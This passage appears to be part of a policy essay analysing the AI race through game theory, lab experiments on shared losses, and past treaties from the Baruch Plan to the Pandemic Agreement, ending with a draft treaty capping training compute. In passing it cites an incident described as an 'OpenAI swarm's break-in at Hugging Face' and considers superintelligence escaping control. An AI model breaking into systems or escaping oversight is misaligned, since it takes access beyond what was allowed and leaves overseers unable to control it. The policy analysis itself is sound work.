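Above that level, the race is an assurance game. Ash's 50% threshold is right if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, it falls to 1%.

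The formula also explains the effect of the even split. Each state gets 50 by holding. A lone racer could gain another 50 or lose the 50 it has, so it should hold if p is above 50%. The split cuts the possible gain to 10, which lowers this threshold to 10/60, or about 17%.

The author thinks it is conservative to assume that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. A commenter points out that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. With Bostrom's life expectancy figures, the formula gives the same 97% limit as his own calculation. So an old politician who expects to get life-extending medicine may be playing a prisoner's dilemma while most of the country is playing an assurance game.

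The post is also right that the formula does not include how bad it is to lose to a rival, so fear of losing cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear does increase how much a state must trust its rival before holding. With p at 60% and q at 80%, a state should hold if it thinks its rival is more than 29% likely to hold. That threshold rises to 50% if the loser gets 0 instead of 20, and to 80% if a government regards defeat as much worse than extinction and values it at −100. Ash and Aschenbrenner's worry is therefore a good argument for strict verification, even if they are wrong about which game is being played.

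In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumption of many supporters of racing that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but conclude that this makes the race an assurance game. Such an advantage would raise the risks of an attack by rivals, a loss of control and a coup at home, so both states would prefer that neither built superintelligence. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states refrain and 1 each if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With these payoffs, a state should refrain if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will refrain. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

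That conclusion depends on the gap between 10 and 2, and the numbers are only illustrations. In the example with two states, if p is 52% and q is 70%, the game is still an assurance game, but each state needs to be 81% confident that the other won't race. Katzke and Futerman also give a case in which a state would race despite the danger. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, it will build one.

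Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, leaves payoffs aside and asks what makes an agreement so hard in practice. The post on the prisoner's dilemma cites Grace in support, so the two disagree less than their titles suggest. Grace argues that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI is hugely dangerous, and that they are among the richest and most capable people in the world. One of them has been a world team champion at the board game Diplomacy. Grace doubts that the details of policing a pause would defeat them if they decided on one together, and asks whether they really have nothing that China's leader wants.

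It's a fair challenge to people who say "arms race" and stop there. But it assumes that the four would want a joint pause, and Amodei, for one, has called a pause undesirable. They may also disagree widely about how great the danger is, in which case the most optimistic of them could prevent a deal. The question about what China's leader wants is about how the gains would be divided. The post on the prisoner's dilemma makes a narrower claim, that a deal is possible in game theory, and leaves open whether it is politically possible.

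Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, find that either game is possible. In their model the first country to build advanced AI gets A and the second gets B. If only one country speeds up, the slower one still has a chance x of being first. Speeding up by either country costs both of them c in added risk. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

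(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and an assurance game if c is larger. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 25%, the dividing line is a cost of 20. If the winner had to hand over 30, leaving 70 and 50, the line would drop to 5. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on the risks and rewards, which is a lot to assume.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), by another RAND author, also considers sabotage. In the simplest version of its model, the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding superweapons and the possibility of a first strike makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential and other systemic risks.

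*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) contains a simple formula for how sharing affects the urge to rush. The leader pays a cost I to build the AI, and safety research has succeeded with probability π. If it has, the runner-up gets a share S of the prize V and the leader gets the rest. A disaster hurts both equally, so it drops out when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better only if

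V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

Suppose building the AI costs 1 and π is 50%. If the runner-up gets 10% of the prize, rushing is worthwhile for any prize above 2.5. That threshold rises to 10 if the runner-up gets 40%, and to 100 at 49%. If the runner-up gets half, no prize is large enough to justify rushing, but everyone would then prefer somebody else to pay for building the AI, even if it were safe.

These formulas assume that the rivals are equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) separates a frontrunner, who may be able to pause from a position of strength, from a laggard, who is tempted to cut corners to catch up. *The IAEA Solution* finds that a leader can sometimes keep a laggard away from a dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries with it. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement because the laggard does better by keeping it. This arrangement resembles the trades Justen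 proposes.

### How careful a racer will be

Developers also choose how carefully to race, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity and ranges from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

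With μ at 1, cutting every corner can make up for the largest possible gap in skill. The paper's formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

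Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 allows only a 20% chance of success. This is close to Amodei's rule that the lead limits how far America can slow down, but in this model the leader can also become safer by reducing enmity. If enmity falls by half, the same lead allows a 40% chance of success.

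Sharing the gains is one way to reduce enmity. If the loser gets a fifth as much as the winner, enmity (e) is 0.8, and two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's face a 37.5% risk of disaster. If the loser gets half as much as the winner, that risk falls to zero, but it is still 42% for teams that know each other's capabilities. Sharing therefore helps less when everyone can see who is ahead.

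Inspectors can check whether a rival is racing without revealing how good its researchers are, so this result need not count against inspections. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that information can also reduce competition, because states compete less when they discover that they are far apart. And in Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team can decline to build the AI, which is the option that matters most to the survival-first view.

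### Whether repeated dealings help

People who deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating later, which sometimes rescues cooperation from a prisoner's dilemma. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, applies this idea to AI developers, who choose in each period whether to cooperate, how much to invest and whether to share what they learn. Young argues that cooperation can last if sharing knowledge brings large enough benefits, verification is affordable and punishment is severe enough. The underlying rule is

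δ ≥ (cheating − cooperating) / (cheating − punishment),

where each word stands for what a developer gets in one period, and δ is how much it values the next period compared with this one. In the example with p at 30%, racing alone brings 70, holding 50 and mutual racing 30. States would hold if they valued the next round at least half as much as the present one, provided there was a next round.

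Young's proof is only a sketch, and it has gaps. It relies on a theorem that assumes perfect monitoring, but the audits in the model catch only 80% of the cheats they examine. The model also requires the harm a developer suffers from its rivals' progress to be large enough for punishment to work but small enough for sharing to be attractive. Both are possible only if shared knowledge is worth more than private progress, which a developer hoping to win everything would deny.

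Young proposes a consortium designed to make sharing worthwhile, whose members would register large training runs in advance and share their models' weights with each other. A member that broke the rules would lose access within 72 hours of the violation being verified. Access to the other members' models would be a strong reason to join, and it is a form of benefit sharing. But a member that left would keep the copies it already had, and sharing weights would give more parties access to dangerous capabilities.

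The deeper problem is that the AI race may end when somebody wins it. Abraham and colleagues therefore give advanced AI a fixed chance of arriving in each round. In the version where each country picks one strategy and sticks to it, suppose a country racing alone would make a net gain of 10 if AI arrived. If the chance of arrival is 5% a round, both countries will hold back as long as doing so earns each about 0.5 more per round before AI arrives than racing alone would. If the chance is 50%, holding back has to earn 10 more per round. Repeated dealings are therefore most useful while superintelligence still seems far away, and a government that waits for proof that it is close will lose much of that benefit.

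### Students facing a shared loss

Researchers can pay students to play games in which a group has to prevent a shared loss, since they can't rerun the AI race to see how often it ends well. The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an influential experiment of this kind in 2008. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group raised €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

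Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target when the risk was 90%, one when it was 50% and none when it was 10%. A student who paid a fair share of €20 would keep €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, each would keep an average of €4 at the 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. The groups facing a 10% risk were therefore sensible not to reach the target. The failures at 90% are more worrying, because cooperation was worth five times as much as doing nothing and half the groups still missed the target, mostly by a little. The groups that failed could learn by playing again, as Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS, but people who fail to prevent extinction cannot try again.

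*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) added inequality and communication to the game, with a 50% risk of loss. A computer made the choices for the first three rounds. In the equal version, every student paid €2 a round. In the unequal version, three students paid €4 a round and three paid nothing, which left the first three with €28 and the others with €40. Students in some groups could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they planned to pay.

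| Groups that reached the target | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal money | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

If everyone in an unequal group paid €2 a round from then on, the rich students would end with €26, compared with an average of €20 if everyone stopped paying. The poor would end with €14 either way, so they would gain nothing from splitting the remaining cost equally. In the successful groups, the rich made up for this by paying more from early on. They paid an average of €3.17 in the first free round, compared with €2.06 for the rich in the groups that failed. Afterwards, 90% of the poor students but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more.

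This is some of the best evidence for the shares-first view, since the poor had a reason to help only if the rich took on more of the cost. But it doesn't support long negotiations before anyone acts. The rich students showed good faith by paying, and two rounds of announcements were enough to bring most groups to the target. The sample was also small enough that, if inequality made no difference, a gap at least as wide as five successes to two in that direction would still occur about one time in six.

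Milinski's and Tavoni's students knew exactly how much they had to raise, but nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before people lose control of it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the effect of an unknown threshold on 400 students in groups of ten. Each could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group, but each student lost €15 if the group bought too few. The students first made non-binding proposals and pledges, then bought their chips in a single round.

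When the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the groups bought an average of 77 chips, although their members proposed an average of 166. Nine of the ten bought fewer than 100, which made the loss certain. The tenth faced a 93% chance of the loss, which then occurred.

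An extra €1 chip explains why. Between 100 and 200, it cut the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer got back €0.20. The chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole, so buying it was a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett and Dannenberg later tried narrower ranges, and Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, report the results:

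| Threshold | Value of an extra €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| Exactly 150 | Up to €15.05 | 80% |

Groups started to succeed only when the chip was worth more to its buyer than it cost. This weakens the hope that a vague fear of superintelligence will bring governments together. But the value of the chip also depends on how much the students stand to lose. If the loss had been €100, an extra chip would have been worth €1.05 even with the widest range. Extinction is a far larger loss than the burden of any precaution, so an unclear threshold may hinder cooperation less with AI, as long as each government believes that its own restraint noticeably lowers the risk.

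Hurlstone and colleagues also tested early warnings on 240 people from an Australian university. Halfway through a ten-round game, some groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold lay within a narrower range. A warning that put the threshold within 10% of its expected value increased cooperation and made a loss less likely, though not reliably. A warning that put it within 30% did not help. An incident like the OpenAI swarm's break-in at Hugging Face is probably an even less precise warning, because governments learn from it that AI is dangerous but not how much further they can safely go.

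Games like these show what happens when researchers change one rule and keep the others the same. They give some reason to expect that a clear danger line and early generosity from the rich would help states to agree. They don't show how likely the United States and China are to agree, and Tavoni and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating. The students had at most €40 at stake, played anonymously and could not punish anyone. Governments have spies, years to negotiate and ways to retaliate, and a deal between the two most important ones would need fewer parties to agree than the six-player game did. But their voters, companies and generals may not want the deal.

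A student who refused to contribute could keep some money, but could not take anyone else's or gain power over the group. The games therefore test whether people will pay to avoid a common danger when nobody can win a large prize by refusing. Even without such a prize, half of Milinski's groups failed when the risk was 90%. A closer test of the AI race would offer a large prize and vary how much of it the winner had to share.

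## How past agreements joined or separated danger and gain

Outside the laboratory, governments have negotiated several times over a shared danger or source of wealth. Two well-known attempts dealt with nuclear energy, one with the ozone layer and one with pandemics. A fifth dealt with mining the deep seabed. It involved no common danger, but its negotiators tried to divide the gains before there were any, as supporters of the shares-first view recommend.

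### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, set out the terms in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would control the world's uranium and thorium. It alone would do research on atomic explosives.

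The Baruch Plan also offered to share the benefits of atomic energy. The Authority would have a duty to promote peaceful uses, and it could license countries to run research reactors, make radioactive tracers and, to some extent, generate power. It would spread its dangerous plants and stockpiles around the world. Baruch didn't say who would pay for this.

International ownership would also have made cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority could run dangerous plants, inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have to work out its purpose. Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and harmless work was "not hard and fast" and that the Authority would have to keep revising it.

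Baruch built on an earlier American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, and Baruch added mandatory inspections backed by sanctions. Under his plan, no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for a long debate.

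The order of the steps was a serious problem. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its know-how only after the controls were working and the penalties were in place. Baruch said that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". The Soviet Union had just as much reason to want reassurance, because it would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had their bombs. If the plan had broken down halfway, the Soviet Union would have been further behind than when it started. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months.

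A US government history published by OSTI, the Department of Energy's information office, attributes the failure of the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy to mistrust on both sides. American troops were leaving Europe while Soviet troops stayed, so the United States wouldn't give up the bomb without controls it trusted. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, objecting that it did not prohibit the bomb. The plan had failed by early 1947.

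Softer terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collects Soviet documents from the period. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. In November 1946 Molotov suggested creating a control body through the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December, six days before the vote, and tested a bomb in August 1949.

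ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes the Baruch Plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit (*Cold War to Code War*). That's fair, but Baruch was also asking the Soviet Union to give up its chance of catching up, and a license for a research reactor was little to offer in return. An American offer to share the benefits of AI with China could fail for the same reason. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) draw a more hopeful lesson, that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. The United States proposed international ownership even though it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

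### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The UN dissolved its commission in 1952, after the Soviet test, and governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The 2026 LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes the IAEA as much weaker than the Authority would have been. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants but does not own them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on those inspections. The common danger was that many more countries would build nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15, 20 or even 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested one keep their weapons for the time being, and all other members promised never to acquire any.

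In return, the countries without bombs got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help from those that already had it, and a promise that every member would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, but Mexico and others insisted on making it an obligation. The countries without bombs also won a limit of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend the treaty. That gave them some leverage over the nuclear powers until 1995, when the members agreed to extend it indefinitely.

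The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has mostly held. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. But the promise of civilian nuclear technology was only one reason that other countries did not build weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had American protection, and the United States pressed its allies hard to join. Many other members could not have afforded a bomb.

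Countries without nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear powers never kept their side of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but all five of the original nuclear powers still have weapons, China's arsenal is growing, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has them has joined it. Defenders of the nuclear powers reply, correctly, that the 1968 treaty requires only negotiations and sets no deadline, which is also why the promise was so easy to make.

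Sharing nuclear technology has also been dangerous. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. India, which was outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, made its 1974 nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

### The Montreal Protocol and its fund

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. These gases destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialized countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries that used very little got an extra ten years.

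China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. They were likely to buy hundreds of millions of refrigerators, which could have cancelled much of the treaty's benefit. They argued that the countries that had caused the damage should pay for the alternatives. At a meeting in June 1990, the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, through which industrialized countries would pay poorer members' "incremental costs", the extra cost of doing without the banned gases, such as that of converting a refrigerator factory. The United States had opposed a new fund until shortly before the meeting.

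The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries had a first three-year budget of $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, which is strong evidence that payment can bring reluctant countries into a treaty. The members also wrote into the protocol that developing countries' ability to cut ozone-depleting chemicals would depend on receiving money and technology. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and neither group can outvote the other.

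Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol. Use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. There has been some cheating. In 2018 researchers taking air samples found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after a crackdown there.

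The ozone layer was an unusually easy case. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country around $20 billion and bring benefits worth more than $1 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country acted. The United States therefore had reason to go ahead whatever China did. Chemical companies could sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricts trade in the banned gases with countries that stay outside it, which gave countries a reason to join besides payment. The payments were also small, with rich countries putting roughly $5 billion into the protocol's fund over more than three decades.

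### The deep seabed

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly that the deep ocean floor held enormous mineral wealth and proposed that it should belong to everybody. Three years later the Assembly declared the seabed beyond national waters to be "the common heritage of mankind". Nobody had mined it commercially, so the declaration is about as close as governments have come to dividing a fortune without knowing which of them would gain most.

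Countries could largely predict who would gain from seabed mining, because everyone knew that only a few rich countries had companies with the necessary technology. Under the Law of the Sea Convention of 1982, a company that wanted to mine the seabed had to find two sites of equal estimated value and give one to the International Seabed Authority. The Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise, could then work that site. Private companies had to be willing to sell the Enterprise their technology, and industrialized countries would help finance its first mine. Limits on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

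President Reagan refused to sign. His objections included the forced sale of technology, the production limits and a procedure that let other countries later change the mining rules without American consent. The convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, but Britain and West Germany did not join either. By the early 1990s it was about to take effect, but hardly any of the countries that could mine the seabed or pay for the Enterprise had joined.

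In 1994 governments therefore rewrote the mining rules. They dropped the compulsory technology sales, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most industrialized countries then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the convention. Commercial mining had still not begun in April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining in international waters.

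The seabed mining agreement is an awkward precedent for the view that countries should agree on shares first. The early agreement on shares mostly bound countries that expected to receive something, while the United States, which had the best technology, refused and waited for better terms. It could wait safely because a delay in seabed mining endangers nobody, whereas a government that stays out of an AI treaty raises the risk to itself as well. Reagan also objected more to the terms on control and technology than to those on money, so a simple share of the profits might have lasted better than a public mining company with a claim on private know-how.

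### The Pandemic Agreement

The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after three years of talks. A new disease can spread worldwide from any country, and scientists need samples and genetic data quickly to develop tests and vaccines. Outbreaks often begin in countries that can't make these products and want assurance that they will receive some. The BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* reports that developing countries are still angry that rich ones hoarded vaccines during Covid-19.

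Indonesia stopped sharing its bird flu viruses in 2007 after an Australian company used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford. WHO members took until 2011 to agree on a system for sharing flu viruses and vaccines, and a flu pandemic broke out in 2009 while they were still negotiating.

Article 12 of the new agreement, as "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces it, extends the idea to other diseases. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would offer the WHO 20% of its vaccines, drugs and tests as it made them. It would donate at least half of that and offer the rest at affordable prices. Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses of Covid vaccine in 2021. If all of them had taken part, the WHO's share would have been 2.2 billion, about twice what COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, had delivered by January 2022.

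Negotiators of the WHO Pandemic Agreement could not agree on how the system for sharing pathogen samples and vaccines would work, so they left the details to an annex. The agreement's protections against pandemics still depend on settling the shares, because the resolution adopting the agreement lets countries sign it only after they adopt the annex (WHO, 2025). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications, which could take years. Article 12 also requires all parts of the sharing system to start at the same time, so rich countries can't begin receiving samples under it and settle how to share vaccines later.

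WHO members missed the May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex and gave themselves another year. A special session could have approved it sooner, but negotiators thought that unlikely (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). They had still not reached consensus when their ninth formal meeting opened on 2 November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). On 13 November they reaffirmed that they would finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). Because the annex was unfinished, no country could sign the agreement a year and a half after its adoption.

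The main dispute is over contracts. In December 2025, more than 80 countries proposed draft standard contracts that would make access to samples conditional on enforceable benefits from the start. The African countries want each country or region to keep control of its own samples and data, and want companies to sign a contract with the WHO before they get access. The European Union (EU) would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access. According to Buder, both plans include binding contracts but differ on when a company's obligations begin. The EU and other industrialized countries say that imposing obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system.

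The EU's chief negotiator has called the demand for contracts a "transactional approach". Indonesia's delegate replied that it was normal to want to know what each side had committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). But the poorer countries' bargaining position may be weaker than it looks, because manufacturers can often get a virus's genetic sequence elsewhere. Pakistan's delegate acknowledged that argument in November, but answered that countries would share faster if they could see what they would get in return.

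Because the whole agreement is linked to the annex, countries would only be asked to follow the agreement voluntarily if a pandemic began now. Gian Luca Burci, writing in the *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* of Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025), warns against letting the annex hold the agreement "hostage" indefinitely. By contrast, amendments to the older International Health Regulations, which do not give anyone a fixed share of vaccines, took effect for most countries in September 2025.

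Developing countries have an equally good reason to want the link, since rich countries would have much less need to finish the annex once they had the surveillance they wanted. But fear of the next pandemic has not sped up the talks. After the September 2026 meeting, several delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Fearon's model predicts such patience when a deal will last.

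### What sharing achieved

| Agreement | Common danger or resource | Sharing in the deal | Who would pay | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atomic war | International ownership, licensed peaceful uses | Not settled | Never took effect |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons | Peaceful technology, promise of disarmament | Countries with the technology | Mostly, but the nuclear powers have not disarmed |
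| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Loss of the ozone layer | Extra costs of poorer members (from 1990) | Industrialized countries | Yes |
| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | Seabed minerals | Mining sites, technology, revenue | Mining companies and industrialized countries | Weakened in 1994, United States still outside |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Pandemics | Vaccines, drugs and tests | Participating manufacturers | Not yet open for signature |

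All four attempts to prevent a common danger included some sharing, which counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's rule that negotiators should not combine survival with any other issue. But five famous cases are not a representative sample, and rivals have also agreed on limits without any payment. In 1963, after years of deadlock over a wider ban, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took ten days to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, because banning those would have required inspections. ControlAI cites the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their nuclear forces.

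The superpowers had comparable weapons and each feared the other's, so a payment would have added little to their reasons for signing arms control treaties. Payment mattered much more to China and India in 1990, because they had contributed little to the ozone problem and had other uses for their money. The arms control treaties are therefore probably a better guide to a deal between Washington and Beijing than the Multilateral Fund, which is a better model for bringing in other countries.

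The Montreal Protocol also shows that countries can agree to reduce a danger first and decide the shares later. They created the fund three years after the protocol, and the delay did little harm because rich countries used most of the CFCs and could start cutting without the others. A system for sharing pathogen samples can't begin that way because it needs samples from poorer countries from the start. AI is more like CFCs in this respect because the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power. They could start limiting it and then negotiate over what other countries receive, though they would still have to settle the terms between themselves.

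Compensating a country also requires putting a price on what it gives up. An accountant can work out what it costs to convert a refrigerator factory, and the fund can pay that amount, but nobody can calculate what China's chance of leading the world in AI is worth. The nuclear powers promised to disarm without specifying how much or by when, and half a century later the countries that received the promise are still waiting for them to fulfill it.

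### Where AI differs

In 1946 the American government owned the country's atomic bombs and the plants that made them, so it could offer them to an international authority. Governments could offer frontier AI less easily, because private companies own most of it. The Pandemic Agreement has the same difficulty, since its 20% rule applies only to manufacturers that sign contracts with the WHO. CFC producers expected to earn money from the substitutes. A halt on superintelligence would let AI companies keep selling their existing models, but that may not satisfy investors who paid for something much bigger.

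Most of the treaties also took far longer than AI may allow. After Pardo's speech, governments took 27 years to agree on a seabed regime that most industrialized countries would accept. They negotiated the Montreal Protocol in only nine months, but took another three years to set up a fund. Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents covered only the next 6 to 12 months. The ten-day talks on nuclear tests are an encouraging exception, but they covered one narrow activity that each side could largely monitor from outside.

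Governments had seen atomic bombs destroy two cities before they debated the Baruch Plan. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may not do such visible harm before people try to govern them. Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had not seen a catastrophe, but British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier, and anyone with the right instruments could measure it.

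AI differs most from the technologies covered by past agreements in that the same system may be both dangerous and valuable. An AI good enough to design new drugs might also help to design a pathogen. A refrigerator without CFCs keeps food just as cold, so people gave up very little when CFCs were phased out. Nuclear energy is closer to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that many proposals for international control started from the fact that it could be used for both power and weapons, and India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. But uranium is heavy and scarce, while anyone who obtains an AI model's weights can copy them almost for free. Sharing the weights would spread the danger along with the benefit, so a treaty would do better to share medicines, money or supervised access.

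In the pandemic talks, one group of countries has the virus samples and another has the vaccine factories, so each has something the other needs. This kind of exchange is mostly missing from AI, where the same few companies and countries create both the danger and the gains. Taiwan can threaten to withhold chips, but most countries have nothing comparable.

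## What a worldwide limit would require, and how far governments and firms have come

Arms control is easier when inspectors can count something, such as missiles. In AI, the best candidate is specialized chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them, each one is expensive, and only a few companies can make them. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Aaron Scher and three colleagues in November 2025, includes the full text of a treaty built around chips. The treaty would hold back superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades, while letting people keep using the AI they already have.

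### What the draft would limit

Scher and colleagues propose limiting the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. They would prefer to limit what the model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve it in advance and may monitor it |
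| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The limit is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much computing as the limit allows to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, since nobody can recall the ones that are free to download. The treaty's technical body could also make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

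For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show the inspectors its code and data and estimate the total computing power it would use. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list.

The draft also restricts research, because a cap on computing wouldn't stop people from finding ways to get more out of each operation. The restrictions cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, methods for training across many scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think it necessary. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential,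 so governments could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organizations. These measures might uncover a large secret project, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of people trying out a new idea on ordinary computers would be much harder to catch.

### Finding the chips and watching them

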